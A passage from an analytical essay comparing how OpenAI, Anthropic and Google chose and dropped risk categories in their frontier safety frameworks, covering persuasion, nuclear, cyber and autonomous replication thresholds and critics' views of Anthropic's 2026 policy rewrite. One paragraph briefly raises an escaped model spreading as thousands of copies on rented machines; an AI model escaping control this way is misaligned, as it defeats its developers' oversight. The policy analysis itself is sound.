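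None of these clauses removes a risk from a list. OpenAI introduced its clause in the same document that dropped persuasion, so it could have kept the category and relaxed the safeguards if a rival released a dangerously persuasive model. But the clause would have been awkward to use, because no rival's framework covered persuasion. Rivals were therefore unlikely to announce that a model had reached the equivalent of High, and OpenAI would have had to test rivals' models itself to establish that.

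OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its main statements about Astra in August and September 2026. It had reached Critical first, so it couldn't point to a less careful rival. The clause therefore hasn't really been tested in cyber either.

### Expertise and access

Perhaps each company lists the risks that its own researchers, or the officials it works with, know how to assess. Google's work on manipulation seems to support this, since few companies could run experiments on that scale. Google published its early research 17 months before it introduced its manipulation threshold, but the large study came out afterward, so some of its expertise may be a result of listing the risk.

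Anthropic's record on nuclear risk is strong evidence against this explanation. Government experts had tested Claude and helped build its nuclear classifier, yet Anthropic then dropped nuclear weapons from its scaling policy. If access to government experts determined which risks a company tracks, Anthropic should have been the company most likely to keep nuclear weapons in its policy.

Persuasion doesn't fit this explanation well either. OpenAI already had tests for it, and Anthropic had published work on measuring how persuasive its models were, but neither company includes it on its voluntary list. All three companies can assess cyber attack, but only two have thresholds for it. Tests of autonomous replication have improved a great deal since 2024, but no company has restored its threshold.

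Expertise best explains OpenAI's decision on nuclear risk, since the company argues that a full study needs classified access. For the other decisions, expertise probably affects how well a company tests for a risk more than whether it tracks the risk.

Access might even make a company less likely to list a risk, because a developer may feel less need for its own threshold once government experts are testing its model. Anthropic mentioned its work with the Department of Energy in the footnote explaining why it had dropped the category.

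### Leaving a risk to someone else

OpenAI says it does not track persuasion because it handles that risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Anthropic likewise keeps its scaling policy focused by leaving other concerns to its Usage Policy and legal documents.

But every risk has other people working on it. OpenAI also has usage rules, trained refusals and misuse investigations for biological weapons and cyber attack, and it still tracks both. Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons in both its compliance document and its scaling policy. Another team's work can make a company comfortable removing a risk, but it doesn't explain why the company removed that risk rather than another.

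The timing is also a problem. OpenAI describes its investigations of misuse as "ongoing" and says it will "continue" to study persuasion, so at least some of this work was under way while persuasion was still a tracked risk. Something else must have changed in 2025, and the obvious candidates are OpenAI's new definition of severe harm and its five criteria.

Relying on other safeguards is easier to justify for nuclear risk, where governments control most of the material and the secrets, than for replication. A usage policy binds customers but can't constrain a model that has escaped, and no public authority has the job of finding and shutting down thousands of copies on rented machines in several countries. The developer's own security and monitoring teams can try to prevent an escape, but nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with one afterwards.

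### The cost of a promise

A threshold places no burden on a developer whose models are far below it, but the burden may be heavy once they get close. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the best-documented example of a company changing its mind about earlier promises.

In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In its present policy, it attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old version committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but Anthropic says that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers' models. It admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful company stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls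 for future models were too rigid.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. Futurism quotes him telling *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI did slow some of its own work six months later. That pause of a few weeks was much shorter than the open-ended one Anthropic feared, but it suggests that a leading company has some room to act alone.

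GovAI reports a second reason, which relates more directly to the lists. Under the old policy, saying that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to say so. The new policy is meant to make it easier for Anthropic to be candid. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

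The researchers at GovAI largely accept this defence. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about the risks. They prefer the third option and point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any protection already in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in a personal post that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, although people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself.

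Critics reply that the promise was meant to be hard to escape. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now judges for itself whether it has made the required "strong argument" for safety. He adds that its conditional commitments don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumes Anthropic would go ahead in that case. Competition is also a poor excuse for leaving out some promises GovAI names, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, because these would have hindered Anthropic little in any race.

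Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't explain the missing cyber row either. It is a reason not to promise a pause, but naming a risk and analysing it twice a year doesn't let anyone else get ahead. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have removed cyber and nuclear risks because it came to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's footnote about scarce materials supports that suggestion for nuclear weapons, but it remains a guess for cyber.

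If the cost of promises explained the lists, a company should name more risks when naming them becomes cheaper. The evidence is mixed:

- OpenAI created its Research Categories in 2025 and moved nuclear risk and replication into them, as one would expect. The duties are light. The company's Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes. But OpenAI didn't use this cheap option for persuasion.
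- Anthropic made its rows much cheaper in 2026 and shortened its list at the same time, the opposite of what one would expect.
- Google's "exploratory" label doesn't make its manipulation threshold much cheaper, since the approval process is the same as for cyber attack.

The explanation fits the companies' compliance documents better. OpenAI names harmful manipulation there without describing a tier, and Anthropic calls its tiers "nascent". Both had a legal reason to mention the risk and apparently wanted to promise little about it.

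### What the companies borrowed from each other

The frameworks resemble one another partly because the companies read each other's. OpenAI credits Meta with informing its five criteria, and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. GovAI says many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations partly by setting an example. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it.

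These acknowledgements concern methods and safeguards. No company says it added or dropped one of the four risks because a rival had. Still, Anthropic, then Google, then OpenAI removed their replication thresholds within about six months, and the timing looks suggestive. All three ended up with thresholds for automated research instead. They could have copied one another or reached the same conclusion from the same research.

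OpenAI's removal of persuasion also made its list more like its rivals'. Mowshowitz had praised the category precisely because the other companies lacked it. But commercial pressure would produce the same change, since a threshold that only one company has can hold back only that company. We can't tell from the published record whether copying its rivals or competing with them explains OpenAI's decision.

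In other areas the companies moved apart. OpenAI demoted nuclear risk while Google and Anthropic both had thresholds that covered it. Google added manipulation after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Anthropic set no cyber threshold, although both its rivals had one. When Anthropic dropped nuclear risk ten months after OpenAI demoted it, it argued, as OpenAI had, that nuclear materials are hard to get. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI, but the two companies could also have reached this argument independently.

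### Evidence of motive

Kaplan's and Karnofsky's statements are the best evidence of motive, because both men helped run the company or write the policy they were describing. But they were explaining why Anthropic stopped promising to pause, not why it left out cyber.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company in April 2025 of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Goldman and Kahn, he objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He also said he was glad overall to see the framework updated. His criticism is informed, but it concerns a different change, and he didn't say what caused it. Marcus, Tegmark and Oren Etzioni, who wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue, were all outsiders inferring a motive from the company's situation and from what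 it published.

OpenAI may have records that would settle why it removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Its framework calls for a broad risk assessment before it chooses those categories, and says the company will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. A published list of the persuasion threat models OpenAI considered, with the criterion each one failed, would show whether the removal followed from the framework's rules. If the list included a fast and severe scenario that OpenAI rejected without a good reason, the commercial explanation would become much more likely.

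Anthropic has not published a comparison of cyber attacks with the threats that did get a row in its table, including rough probabilities and damages. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic thinks a cyber catastrophe is unlikely, considers its other documents sufficient, would prefer not to have a cyber threshold, or all three.
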